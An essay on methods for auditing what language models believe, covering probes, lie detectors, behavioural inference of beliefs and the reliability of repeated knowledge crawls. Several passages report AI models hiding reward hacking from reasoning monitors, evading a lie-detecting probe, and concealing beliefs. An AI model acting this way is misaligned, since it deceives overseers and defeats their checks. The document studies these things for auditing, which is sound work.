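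*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looks at characters from past eras, when people held beliefs we now know to be false. Its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. However, the researchers also trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of the era believed from those they did not, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. So a model can represent "this character would accept it" separately from "this is true", and an auditor who wants the model's own belief needs to know which of the two a probe detects.

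### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

The strongest evidence that maps leave things out comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer and measure how often the correct one gets the higher score:

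*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The scores can come from outside or inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

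One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the name B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, produced these rankings:

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
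| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| Probability of replying "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe did better than the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

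A crawl depends on what a model writes, so it would probably have recorded BMW as the maker of the bus. It could also miss a correct answer no matter how many times the auditor repeated the crawl. Gekhman and colleagues' findings strengthen the case for treating a missing triple as weak evidence that the model lacks the belief. They are also a reason to prefer belief graphs to crawls, because the models were generally better at judging an answer than at producing it. An auditor who suspects that a map is missing something should give it to the model as a complete statement and ask whether it is true.

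The 40% gap may not all be hidden belief. The researchers trained the probe on labelled questions, but the external scores had no comparable training, so some of the gap may reflect what the probe learned from the labels. They also looked only at facts with a known right answer. Their measure counts a confident mistake as a lack of knowledge, so it would not reveal a false belief that a model held but didn't write down.

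The more basic difficulty is that hidden knowledge does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The probe found enough information in Gemma's activations to identify Volvo Buses, but the model would usually have written BMW. If a belief is a stable tendency to treat a statement as true, Gemma didn't clearly believe that Volvo Buses made the B58. To find out whether Gemma ever uses the information the probe found, an auditor could ask it for a list of spare parts for the bus and see which company's parts it includes.

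### Withholding

A model may fail to give an answer because it can't retrieve it or because it has learned not to give it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to hide their beliefs. The detectors were two probes, a classifier that used the model's output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detected instructed lying better in more capable models.

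Cooney then tried them on 13 models whose hidden beliefs carried over to new tasks. Both probes and the output classifier did much worse. Only the judge remained strong, scoring 0.82 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs appeared in their written reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Probes may be least reliable on the models auditors most need to check.

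Training can also unintentionally separate what a model writes from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. The model's use of terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to get a good grade) fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for these terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

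In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It doesn't show that the model decided to hide anything, since training can favour reasoning that omits certain words even if the model has no plan to conceal anything.

Belief maps could likewise become uninformative if developers used them as a training target, though this is speculation, because the Gemini run involved reasoning about shortcuts, not maps of beliefs. Suppose a developer penalised a model each time it drew a link from Earth's distance from the Sun to the seasons. The model might learn the correct explanation, which would improve both its maps and its other work. Or it might learn only to leave out the link, and still write programs in which January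 is the sunniest month in Boston. The second outcome may be easier to produce with a map than with reasoning, because a model often uses its reasoning to reach an answer but doesn't need a map it drew in another conversation. A developer could check for this by comparing the maps with the model's work on tasks not used in the training.

Probes have the same weakness. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to evade the probe they had designed to read knowledge the model wouldn't reveal. They recommend using probe readings as one signal among several in an audit.

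### Labels, access and links

Probes reduce an auditor's dependence on what a model writes, but they don't remove it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a lie-detecting probe on replies labeled "honest" or "lie". A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly, so the label depends on another written answer. Gekhman and colleagues similarly trained their probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, and Cooney used written reasoning to verify hidden beliefs. If written answers misrepresent a model's beliefs, a probe trained on them may learn the same mistake.

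The auditor also needs the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through a website or programming interface don't usually provide. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* trains a separate probe for each of four open models, so a new model would need its own probe. The labelled data can also be incomplete. The researchers wanted to test the probes on three further kinds of lie, but had data on all three for only one of the models.

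The last limit matters most for belief maps. A probe normally tests one statement at a time. It can test "distance from the Sun causes the seasons", which covers a single labelled link. But it doesn't reveal whether the model's view of the seasons depends on its view of distance, or whether the two topics merely appear in the same texts.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on simple statements and tests them on pairs joined by "and" or "or", using Llama 3.1 8B. This checks whether a probe can follow the logical relation between two statements. A probe passes if it ranks true combinations above false ones more often than chance, which is too weak a standard for an audit.

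*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* finds relations in a model's activations. When a model reads a story about two characters and their objects, it gives each character, object and state an internal marker for whether it came first or second. It then copies the character's and object's markers to the activations of the word that describes the object's state, which binds the three together much like a triple. When someone asks what a character believes, the model uses the markers to find the right state. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also updates the observing character's beliefs. However, the model has only just read about these relations, and the beliefs belong to fictional characters.

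To investigate the model's own beliefs about the seasons, an auditor could steer it towards rejecting the distance claim and check whether a probe's reading changes for "both hemispheres have summer at the same time". The auditor would also need to probe unrelated statements, such as one about the capital of France. When Hase and colleagues changed a model's weights to reverse one judgement, they often changed unrelated answers too, and steering could cause similar damage. If only the reading for the hemispheres changed, the auditor would have some evidence of a link between the two claims, without having asked the model to draw one.

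## The case for inferring beliefs from what a model does

An auditor who can't read a model's activations can still observe its choices. If a model recommends a kidney test for some patients and not others, that is evidence of how likely it takes kidney disease to be in each case, even if nobody asks it for a probability. Some philosophers think patterns like this are all there is to having a belief. If they are right, the auditor doesn't need to find a record of the belief inside the model.

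### Beliefs as predictions of behaviour

Philosophers call this view interpretationism. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an observer who treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, the system has the beliefs attributed to it by the interpretation that predicts best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a woman who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions form a pattern once we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming.

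One objection is that this makes beliefs too easy to have. Dennett considers a lectern that "believes" it stands at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. The strategy correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that, so the attribution adds nothing. In a blog post, Wilder adds that an observer can explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. The observer therefore needs a standard for what a rational agent would believe on the evidence, even though neither people nor models fully meet it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that attributing beliefs to language models, unlike attributing them to apples, is useful because beliefs and intentions explain well how models use new names to refer to new things. If so, anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat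 more confident that models have beliefs.

Beliefs don't predict behaviour by themselves. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they mind getting wet. A model that recommends a kidney test for everyone may believe the disease is common, or it may treat a missed case as much worse than an unnecessary test. An auditor who wants to separate the belief from the preference has to vary the stakes or use a test that works whatever the model's preferences are.

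An interpretationist treats a belief map as one more piece of the model's behaviour. The map's link from Earth's distance from the Sun to the seasons is evidence of a belief to the extent that it helps predict the model's other behaviour, such as whether its program for the Boston roof makes January the sunniest month.

Dennett also gives a reason to be careful with a map's wording. He imagines a waiter asking a customer who orders baked beans how many they want. Conversation often forces people to state their beliefs more precisely than they hold them, which can make beliefs look like sentences stored in the head. Requiring a label such as "causes" on a map can force similar precision on a model whose other behaviour may fit only the vaguer "has something to do with".

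Dennett accepts that when two interpretations predict behavior equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. If a model's answers about the seasons depend on the setting and no further question can distinguish between the explanations, an interpretationist auditor should report that result rather than pick one belief.

### Testing a stated probability against decisions

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for internal representations of belief, one of which was *use*. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* applies a similar idea to the probabilities that models state. The researchers gave four model settings information about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same information and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Asking people for their beliefs first can change what they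 do next, but the model made its decision without seeing the earlier question.

The researchers used real data on heart disease and diabetes, along with cases of fever and crying in children simulated from a paediatric expert's knowledge. They tested whether a roughly rational agent could believe the stated probabilities and still make the same decisions. The test assumes nothing about the agent's preferences except that they depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

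The first condition is that the stated probability should include all the information the model uses about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100. If the condition holds, the disease should be about equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If 18 of the 40 are ill but only 12 of the 60, the decisions contain information that is missing from the stated probability.

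All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but most of the failures were small. The researchers trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability, then gave it the model's decision as well. For Llama 4 Scout, adding the decision reduced the program's squared error by an average of 15%. For DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, the averages were 5% to 6%, and for two of those three the uncertainty range included zero.

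The second condition is that decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. A model that gives one patient a probability of 10% and another 60% should be at least as likely to act in the second case. Nine combinations clearly met this condition, six were consistent with a weaker version, and Llama 4 Scout violated it on the fever cases.

A model could pass both tests without holding the belief it states. The researchers point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and then act consistently with the false report. A model could also fail the first test without holding anything back. If its stated probability varies between conversations, a decision from another conversation may add information only because it is a second measurement of the same belief.

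### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder build that kind of noise into their method by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of a latent belief, *z*, a number between 0 and 1. Each case has its own *z*, and they test whether it predicts the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In medicine, the question was whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease.
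- In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, the question was whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. The transcripts came from games between AI models.
- In social science, the question was whether people in one condition of a survey experiment would score higher on average than people in another.

For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. In three, it estimated how likely the answer was to be yes: as a number, as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a range of probabilities. In another, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve varied the stakes in three ways, at four levels each. For example, one told the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A third said that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless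 screening. An agent that cares only about the average result should treat these three the same, because the bet breaks even at 20% (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0).

The formula for a yes-or-no decision is:

logit Pr(action) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Smolin and Wilder estimate *a* and *b* separately for each prompt, and require *b* to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model's decision threshold is the point where logit(*z*) equals −*a*/*b*, at which the model is equally likely to act or not. The larger *b* is, the more sharply the model switches at the threshold and the less noisy its choices are.

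Suppose *a* is 2.77 and *b* is 2 for the screening decision. The threshold is then a belief of 20%. The model recommends screening about 16% of the time at *z* = 0.1 and about 88% of the time at *z* = 0.4.

Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of *z* by assuming that the model's stated probabilities scatter around it. They estimate the formulas on some cases and test them on others. In a test case, they infer *z* from the three probability answers alone and predict the thirteen decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the probability answers.

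For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), where guessing would give 50%. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models did much worse, and their choices changed only weakly and noisily with *z*. The weaker result for Llama 3.1 70B on Werewolf needs extra caution, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases with 16 readable answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for that model.

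The most capable models also remained predictable in new conditions. Smolin and Wilder estimated the relation between belief and action from two of the three ways of describing the stakes and tested it on the third, and did the same with the domains. R² was still about 0.6 to 0.8. A relation that holds in new conditions is better evidence for a belief than one that holds only for the kind of question used to fit it.

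An auditor may not need 16 prompts, because for the best models the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers. Performance is measured as concordance above 0.5, so if those other answers reached 0.90, the stated probability would have to exceed 0.86. The stated probability was a worse guide for weaker models, whose decision thresholds also depended on the wording. Their threshold was often higher for accepting a bet than for taking an equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion rather than inconsistent beliefs. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

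A sceptic could reply that *z* describes the patient more than the model. Any sensible method would rank an elderly patient with high blood pressure above a healthy young one, so answers about the two would be predictable even if the model had no belief. Smolin and Wilder partly answer this objection with a further experiment. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. The patient's details can't explain this because they were the same throughout.

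But the experiment also makes it less clear whether the belief belongs to the model as its developer released it or to the model together with one conversation. The answers from different conversations still predicted one another reasonably well, so the model seems to contribute something to all of them. An auditor should nevertheless be wary of attributing to the model a belief that it reached through one piece of reasoning.

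Another limitation is that all 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering. A model could have estimated the probability each time and compared it with the stakes, which would make its decisions consistent with its stated probability. Its decisions might not be consistent with that probability when it acts without being asked to reason.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested a different kind of report. They asked the model which feature of a choice had mattered most to it, and compared its answer with a statistical reconstruction of its choices.

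The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off between attributes. The model had to pick an option and name the most important attribute in one line, such as "A. Safety."

For each type of choice, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute and 100 to test the estimates. They showed every problem in four versions that varied the order of the attributes and of the options, and ran each version three times. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning.

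Their formula resembles Smolin and Wilder's, but uses the visible attributes where the other uses a hidden belief:

logit Pr(choose A) = *β*₀ + the sum of *β* × *d* over the four attributes

Here *d* is how many levels better option A is on an attribute, and *β* is the weight of that attribute. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is its "driver". The following numbers are invented, and *β*₀ is zero:

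| Attribute | Weight (*β*) | A's advantage (*d*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Durability | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to +0.2, so the formula predicts A with a probability of 55%. The driver is efficacy. Safety has a larger effect, but it favours B. If the model chose A and cited durability, its stated reason would not match the driver.

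The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test problems. A rule that gave all attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models had fairly consistent priorities. But the attribute they named was the one that drove the choice only 61.0% of the time. A blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and naming any attribute that favoured the chosen option would be right more often, since at most three attributes could favour it.

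Some of the mismatches were near ties between the top two attributes. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases when the top two contributions were most similar, and in 11% when they were furthest apart. The models didn't name attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

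The driver is only a reconstruction, so a mismatch could mean the formula was wrong and the model's stated reason was right. Freedman and Toni tested this by removing attributes from the prompt in 314 mismatches from three combinations of model and topic. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore the better guide on average, though the named attribute often mattered too.

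Asking the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1 didn't help. The attribute with the largest effect according to these scores matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost the same as before. The scores were more consistent across versions of a problem, but the choices they implied agreed less well with the formula's predictions, so an auditor who preferred the scores for their consistency would not have had a more valid measure.

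The scores suggest one reason for the mismatches. In three of the eight model settings, attributes on which the two options were equal scored above zero about 88% of the time, even though such attributes can't favour either option. The models may have been partly rating how important safety is for drugs in general, rather than how much it mattered to this choice. People could easily confuse the two as well.

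Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs" in a weak sense that applies only to decisions of this kind. The term draws on *Superficialism About Belief*, in which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that what a system believes depends on its actual and potential behaviour and its conscious experience, not on its deeper architecture.

### Probabilities and reasons in a belief map

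Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that models are good at reporting their beliefs, and Freedman and Toni's suggest that they are mediocre at it. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the reports were about different things. A model can estimate a patient's probability of kidney disease from the patient's details, but giving the reason for a choice means describing how the model reached it, which takes more than knowledge about drugs.

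This probably isn't the whole explanation. Smolin and Wilder's best results came from stronger models, and all their prompts asked for reasoning first. Freedman and Toni told the models not to explain. When they switched on extended reasoning, the attribute the model named was more often the one driving its answers for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three topics. For GPT-5-nano on policies, the match rate rose from 55% to 75%. The rate fell for Ministral-3-14B, for which they had to use a different version of the model. The two studies also scored models differently, and picking the exact top attribute is harder than putting two cases in the right order. Neither study asked the same model for both kinds of report on the same cases. An auditor could ask a model for each kidney patient's probability and the detail that most affected it, then change that detail.

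An auditor can use a belief map to ask a model to report both its beliefs and its reasons. The auditor can ask how likely the model thinks it is that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, and a capable model's answer should be a useful measurement. But if the auditor asks which links led the model to its answer about summer in Sydney, the model has to report its reasons. The auditor should trust that report less, even when both reports use the same links.

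The auditor could adapt Freedman and Toni's method to find out whether the model uses the distance link. Each question would describe two roofs on particular dates, giving the Sun's height at noon, the length of the day and Earth's distance from the Sun, and ask which roof gets more sunlight. Distance should have a small weight, because Earth receives only about 7% more sunlight at its nearest point than at its furthest. If distance often outweighed large differences in the Sun's height, the model would be relying on the mistake, whatever reason it gave. Listing the distance could encourage the model to use it, so the auditor should also ask some questions that give only the place and date.

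### From one number to a network

Even a very accurate *z* is a belief about only one yes-or-no question. Describing each case with two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions, but all 16 prompts about a patient concerned kidney disease, so there was little for a second number to capture. The result doesn't show how the model's belief about kidney disease is connected to its beliefs about blood pressure or age.

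Without those connections, it's hard to tell what the number is a belief about. In Dennett's example, we might say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is more clearly about heat if the thermostat can detect the temperature in several ways and use it for several purposes. Similarly, a model's *z* for kidney disease might only measure how ill a patient seems overall. An auditor could check by asking the same 16 questions about another disease and seeing whether the two numbers differ when they should.

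Some interpretationists would require such connections before attributing any belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for having beliefs. Philosophers disagree about the form of these connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some compare beliefs to a geographical map, on which moving a mountain north also changes its distance from the coast. Others compare them to stored sentences, where changing one leaves the others unchanged until the believer works out what follows.

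An auditor could look for these connections much as they would with steering and probes, but without access to the model's activations. They would infer a separate *z* for each linked claim about the seasons, give the model evidence about one claim, and check whether the *z* values for the others change as the links predict.

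## Whether the same map comes back on a second attempt

An auditor should repeat a map before interpreting it, because a link that appears in only some attempts may not reflect a stable belief. If links change between attempts even without new evidence, the auditor also can't tell whether new evidence has changed the model's beliefs.

Shavelson and colleagues separate three questions about the reliability of concept maps: whether different raters give a map the same score, whether a student would draw much the same map on another occasion if nobody had taught them anything in between, and whether the score depends on which terms the tester supplied. The second question is easier to study with a language model than with a student. Students may learn something from drawing the first map, but a model with fixed weights can start a new conversation with no memory of the last one.

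### Agreement between raters

In *Concept Map Assessment of Classroom Learning* (1999), McClure, Sonak and Suen gave 63 education undergraduates 90 minutes of training and then had them draw maps of 20 concepts from their psychology course. Twelve graduate students worked in pairs to score all the maps, and each pair used a different method. Some raters gave the whole map a mark from 1 to 10, some gave each proposition 0 to 3 points, and some used a version of Novak and Gowin's system, with points for hierarchy and cross-links. Half of the pairs had a criterion map drawn by the course's professor.

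The reliability of each method depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between students:

Reliability = student variance ÷ (student variance + student-by-rater variance)

The student-by-rater variance is high when one rater prefers the first student's map and the other prefers the second's. For propositions scored with a criterion map, the student variance was 80.83 and the student-by-rater variance 26.01, which gives 80.83 ÷ 106.84, or 0.76. This was the highest of the six results:

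| What the raters scored | Without a criterion map | With a criterion map |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposition | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| The whole map at once | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Propositions, hierarchy and cross-links | 0.41 | 0.23 |

McClure and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much a rater has to keep in mind. A rater who judges one proposition at a time can also consult the professor's map, but a rater who is already judging a whole map may find that too much to keep in mind. This is plausible, but each method had only two raters, so some of the differences may come from the raters rather than the methods.

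The formula also does not count it as error when one rater is stricter with everyone. This doesn't matter to a teacher who only wants to rank a class. But an auditor who compares the score of a model's map with a fixed pass mark should count this difference as error, which would lower the best result from 0.76 to about 0.55.

Better preparation can make raters agree much more closely. In the chemistry study by Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, two raters scored 48 students' maps using the inventory that listed a grade for every proposition, so they had much less to decide. Their reliability was between 0.95 and 0.99 for proposition accuracy, convergence and salience.

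High agreement can also come from leaving out a rater who disagrees with the others. In the Connecticut project where teachers turned pupils' essays into maps, reliability averaged about 0.8, but Shavelson and colleagues note that the researchers had dropped one teacher's scores for differing too much from the others'. An auditor who drops a rater should report it, because that rater may have found an ambiguity in the scoring rules.

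### Different terms and different occasions

Ruiz-Primo describes a test of whether the choice of terms matters. Forty high school students mapped the same chemistry topic with two lists of ten terms that had four terms in common. Average scores hardly differed between the lists, and reliability across raters and lists was 0.89 for proposition accuracy and about 0.83 for salience.

However, the largest source of error was that some students did better with one list and some with the other. These differences largely cancel out in a class average, but an auditor of a single model has no class to average over. They should try several lists, especially since the overlap between these two may have made the scores look more stable than they would be with entirely different terms.

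Changing the type of task had a larger effect. In another study that Ruiz-Primo describes, 152 students drew a map from scratch and also filled in the blanks on partly completed maps. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.46 on average. The students scored close to full marks on the partly completed maps, while their own maps showed only partial knowledge. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a fill-in-the-blanks map as a repeat of one the model drew from scratch.

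None of these figures shows whether a student would draw the same map again. In the studies of rater agreement by McClure and colleagues and by Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, each student drew only one map. In 2000, Ruiz-Primo listed variation between occasions among the sources of error that her group had not yet studied. When medical trainees mapped the same subjects on two occasions, the raters differed little, but the trainees' relative scores shifted so much that a dependable score would have needed four or five maps from each person.

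Researchers use generalizability theory to separate these sources of error. *Application of Generalizability Theory to Concept-Map Assessment Research* (Yin and Shavelson, 2004) also uses it to design assessments. An auditor could use it to decide whether to spend money on more raters, more lists of terms or more repeats.

### Thirty repeated crawls

The fullest test of repeated maps from a language model is in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. In the summer of 2025, Luca Giordano and Simon Razniewski ran the crawl described earlier 30 times with GPT-4.1-mini, ten times on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They used the same prompts and starting entity for every run on a topic, and set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero.

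Giordano and Razniewski illustrate their comparisons with two short lists of entities:

- Run 1: Hammurabi, Marduk Temple, Nebuchadnezzar
- Run 2: Hammurabi, Temple of Marduk

The exact overlap is the number of names that appear on both lists divided by the number of different names across the two. Only "Hammurabi" is on both, and the lists contain four different names in total, so the overlap is 1/4, or 0.25.

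For the semantic comparison, a program turns each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two names match if their similarity is at least 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. If "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" pass this threshold, two of the three names in run 1 (67%) have a match in run 2, and both names in run 2 (100%) have a match in run 1. The average is about 83%.

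The difference between 0.25 and 83% exaggerates the effect of wording, because the two measures divide by different totals. By the second measure, one of the three names in run 1 and one of the two in run 2 have an exact match, an average of 42%. Allowing for different wording raises that figure to 83%.

The same conversion helps with the real results. For two lists of equal length, the share of each list that appears on the other is 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap). The third column of figures below applies this formula to the published overlaps:

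| Topic | Entities per run | Exact overlap | Exact matches, converted | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | about 50% | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | about 58% | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | about 68% | 69.0% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". The converted figures support this only weakly, since allowing for different wording adds about 8 percentage points for Babylon and very little for the other two topics. Likewise, in one of their own comparisons, 1,060 entities from the first Babylon run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of those had a semantic match.

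The 0.95 threshold is strict and probably misses some rewordings. When the researchers checked 20 entities that seemed to be missing from the second run, they found five under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", but most of the 20 were really missing.

The databases varied less in size than in content. The number of entities typically varied by 12% to 18% of the average. This is useful for estimating the cost of a crawl, but it isn't evidence of stable beliefs, because databases of the same size can contain different statements.

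Whole triples recurred less often than entities, since the subject, relation and object all have to match. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 1,160 appeared in every run and 32,461 in just one. In an average run of about 11,700 triples, around 10% appeared in all ten runs and 28% appeared in no other run.

Better-known entities, as measured by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, were more likely to recur. For Babylon, the exact overlap rose from 0.22 for entities that weren't in Wikidata to 0.51 for the best-known quarter, and semantic matches rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. The pattern for the DAX 40 was similar, except for a slight dip among the best-known entities. An auditor can therefore trust a single run more for famous kings than for minor officials.

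### Changing the conditions

Giordano and Razniewski also changed one condition at a time in the Babylon crawl:

| What changed between runs | Exact overlap | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 instead of 0 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language, with names translated into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Changing the starting entity or the temperature added little to the variation that already existed between runs. Runs that began from an obscure deity or a type of merchant matched one another about as well as runs that all began from Hammurabi. An auditor can't make a crawl repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero.

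Changing the language made a much larger difference. The Turkish run ended with 412 entities and the Russian one with 6,016. Some of the disagreement comes from measurement, because automatic translation can give the same temple two English names, and the researchers used a different program to compare meanings across languages. These problems are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference in size. If a hospital plans to use a model in Turkish, the auditor should map it in Turkish.

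Low overlap between two different models isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because the models may hold different beliefs. The table also leaves out the three models whose crawls never finished: Llama 4 Scout, Teuken and DeepSeek-R1. After 96 hours, DeepSeek-R1 had produced about 1.2 million triples, most of them made up. The auditor would have to choose when to stop these crawls, and the database would depend on that choice.

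These results are from 2025, and GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even then. An auditor should repeat the test on the model they are studying rather than rely on these figures.

### Keeping only what recurs

Combining several runs can produce a more stable map. Giordano and Razniewski kept only the Babylon entities that appeared in all of runs 1 to 3, then did the same for runs 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. When they compared the three shorter lists, semantic matches rose from 58.3% to 75%. But the lists contained only 689, 564 and 671 entities, well under half the number in an average run.

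They used a looser rule for the databases they published, keeping every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This left 12,738 Babylon triples, or 24% of the total. They chose three because the number of surviving triples falls steeply as the threshold rises to about three, and more slowly after that. This is a reasonable way to choose the size of a database, but it doesn't show that the model believes a triple that appeared in three runs more firmly than one that appeared in two.

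The three-run rule can remove statements that the model makes every time it covers a subject. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature in Babylonian myth, in runs 1 and 5. The other eight runs had no triples about it, so the rule removes all seven.

Suppose a triple has a 20% chance of appearing in any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it appears at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance that it appears at least three times is only 32%, so the rule would remove about two-thirds of such triples.

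This is a serious drawback for an audit, because the unusual errors that make a crawl worth running may appear in only one or two runs. The rule also doesn't remove a popular falsehood if the model repeats it in every run. Combining runs is a good way to produce a tidy reference database, but an auditor should keep all the triples and record how many runs each one appeared in.

### Unstable beliefs or incomplete samples

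A triple that appears in only one run could mean that the model has no settled view on the matter. Or the model could hold a stable belief that the other runs didn't happen to collect. The count alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it combines two probabilities:

Chance that a triple appears = chance that the crawl asks about its subject × chance that the model then writes it

The crawl seems to have rarely queried the model about the Celestial Bull, but the model gave the same answer each time. A triple about Hammurabi that appears in two runs out of ten would have the same count for a different reason. Every run started with a query about Hammurabi, so the model must have left that triple out of its answer in the other eight.

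The results for Hammurabi are mixed. The number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40, and all 14 in the shortest answer were also in the longest. This looks like the same knowledge listed at different lengths. But runs 2 and 5, with 33 and 17 triples, had only three in common. They may have shared more facts in different words, since the researchers counted only exact matches.

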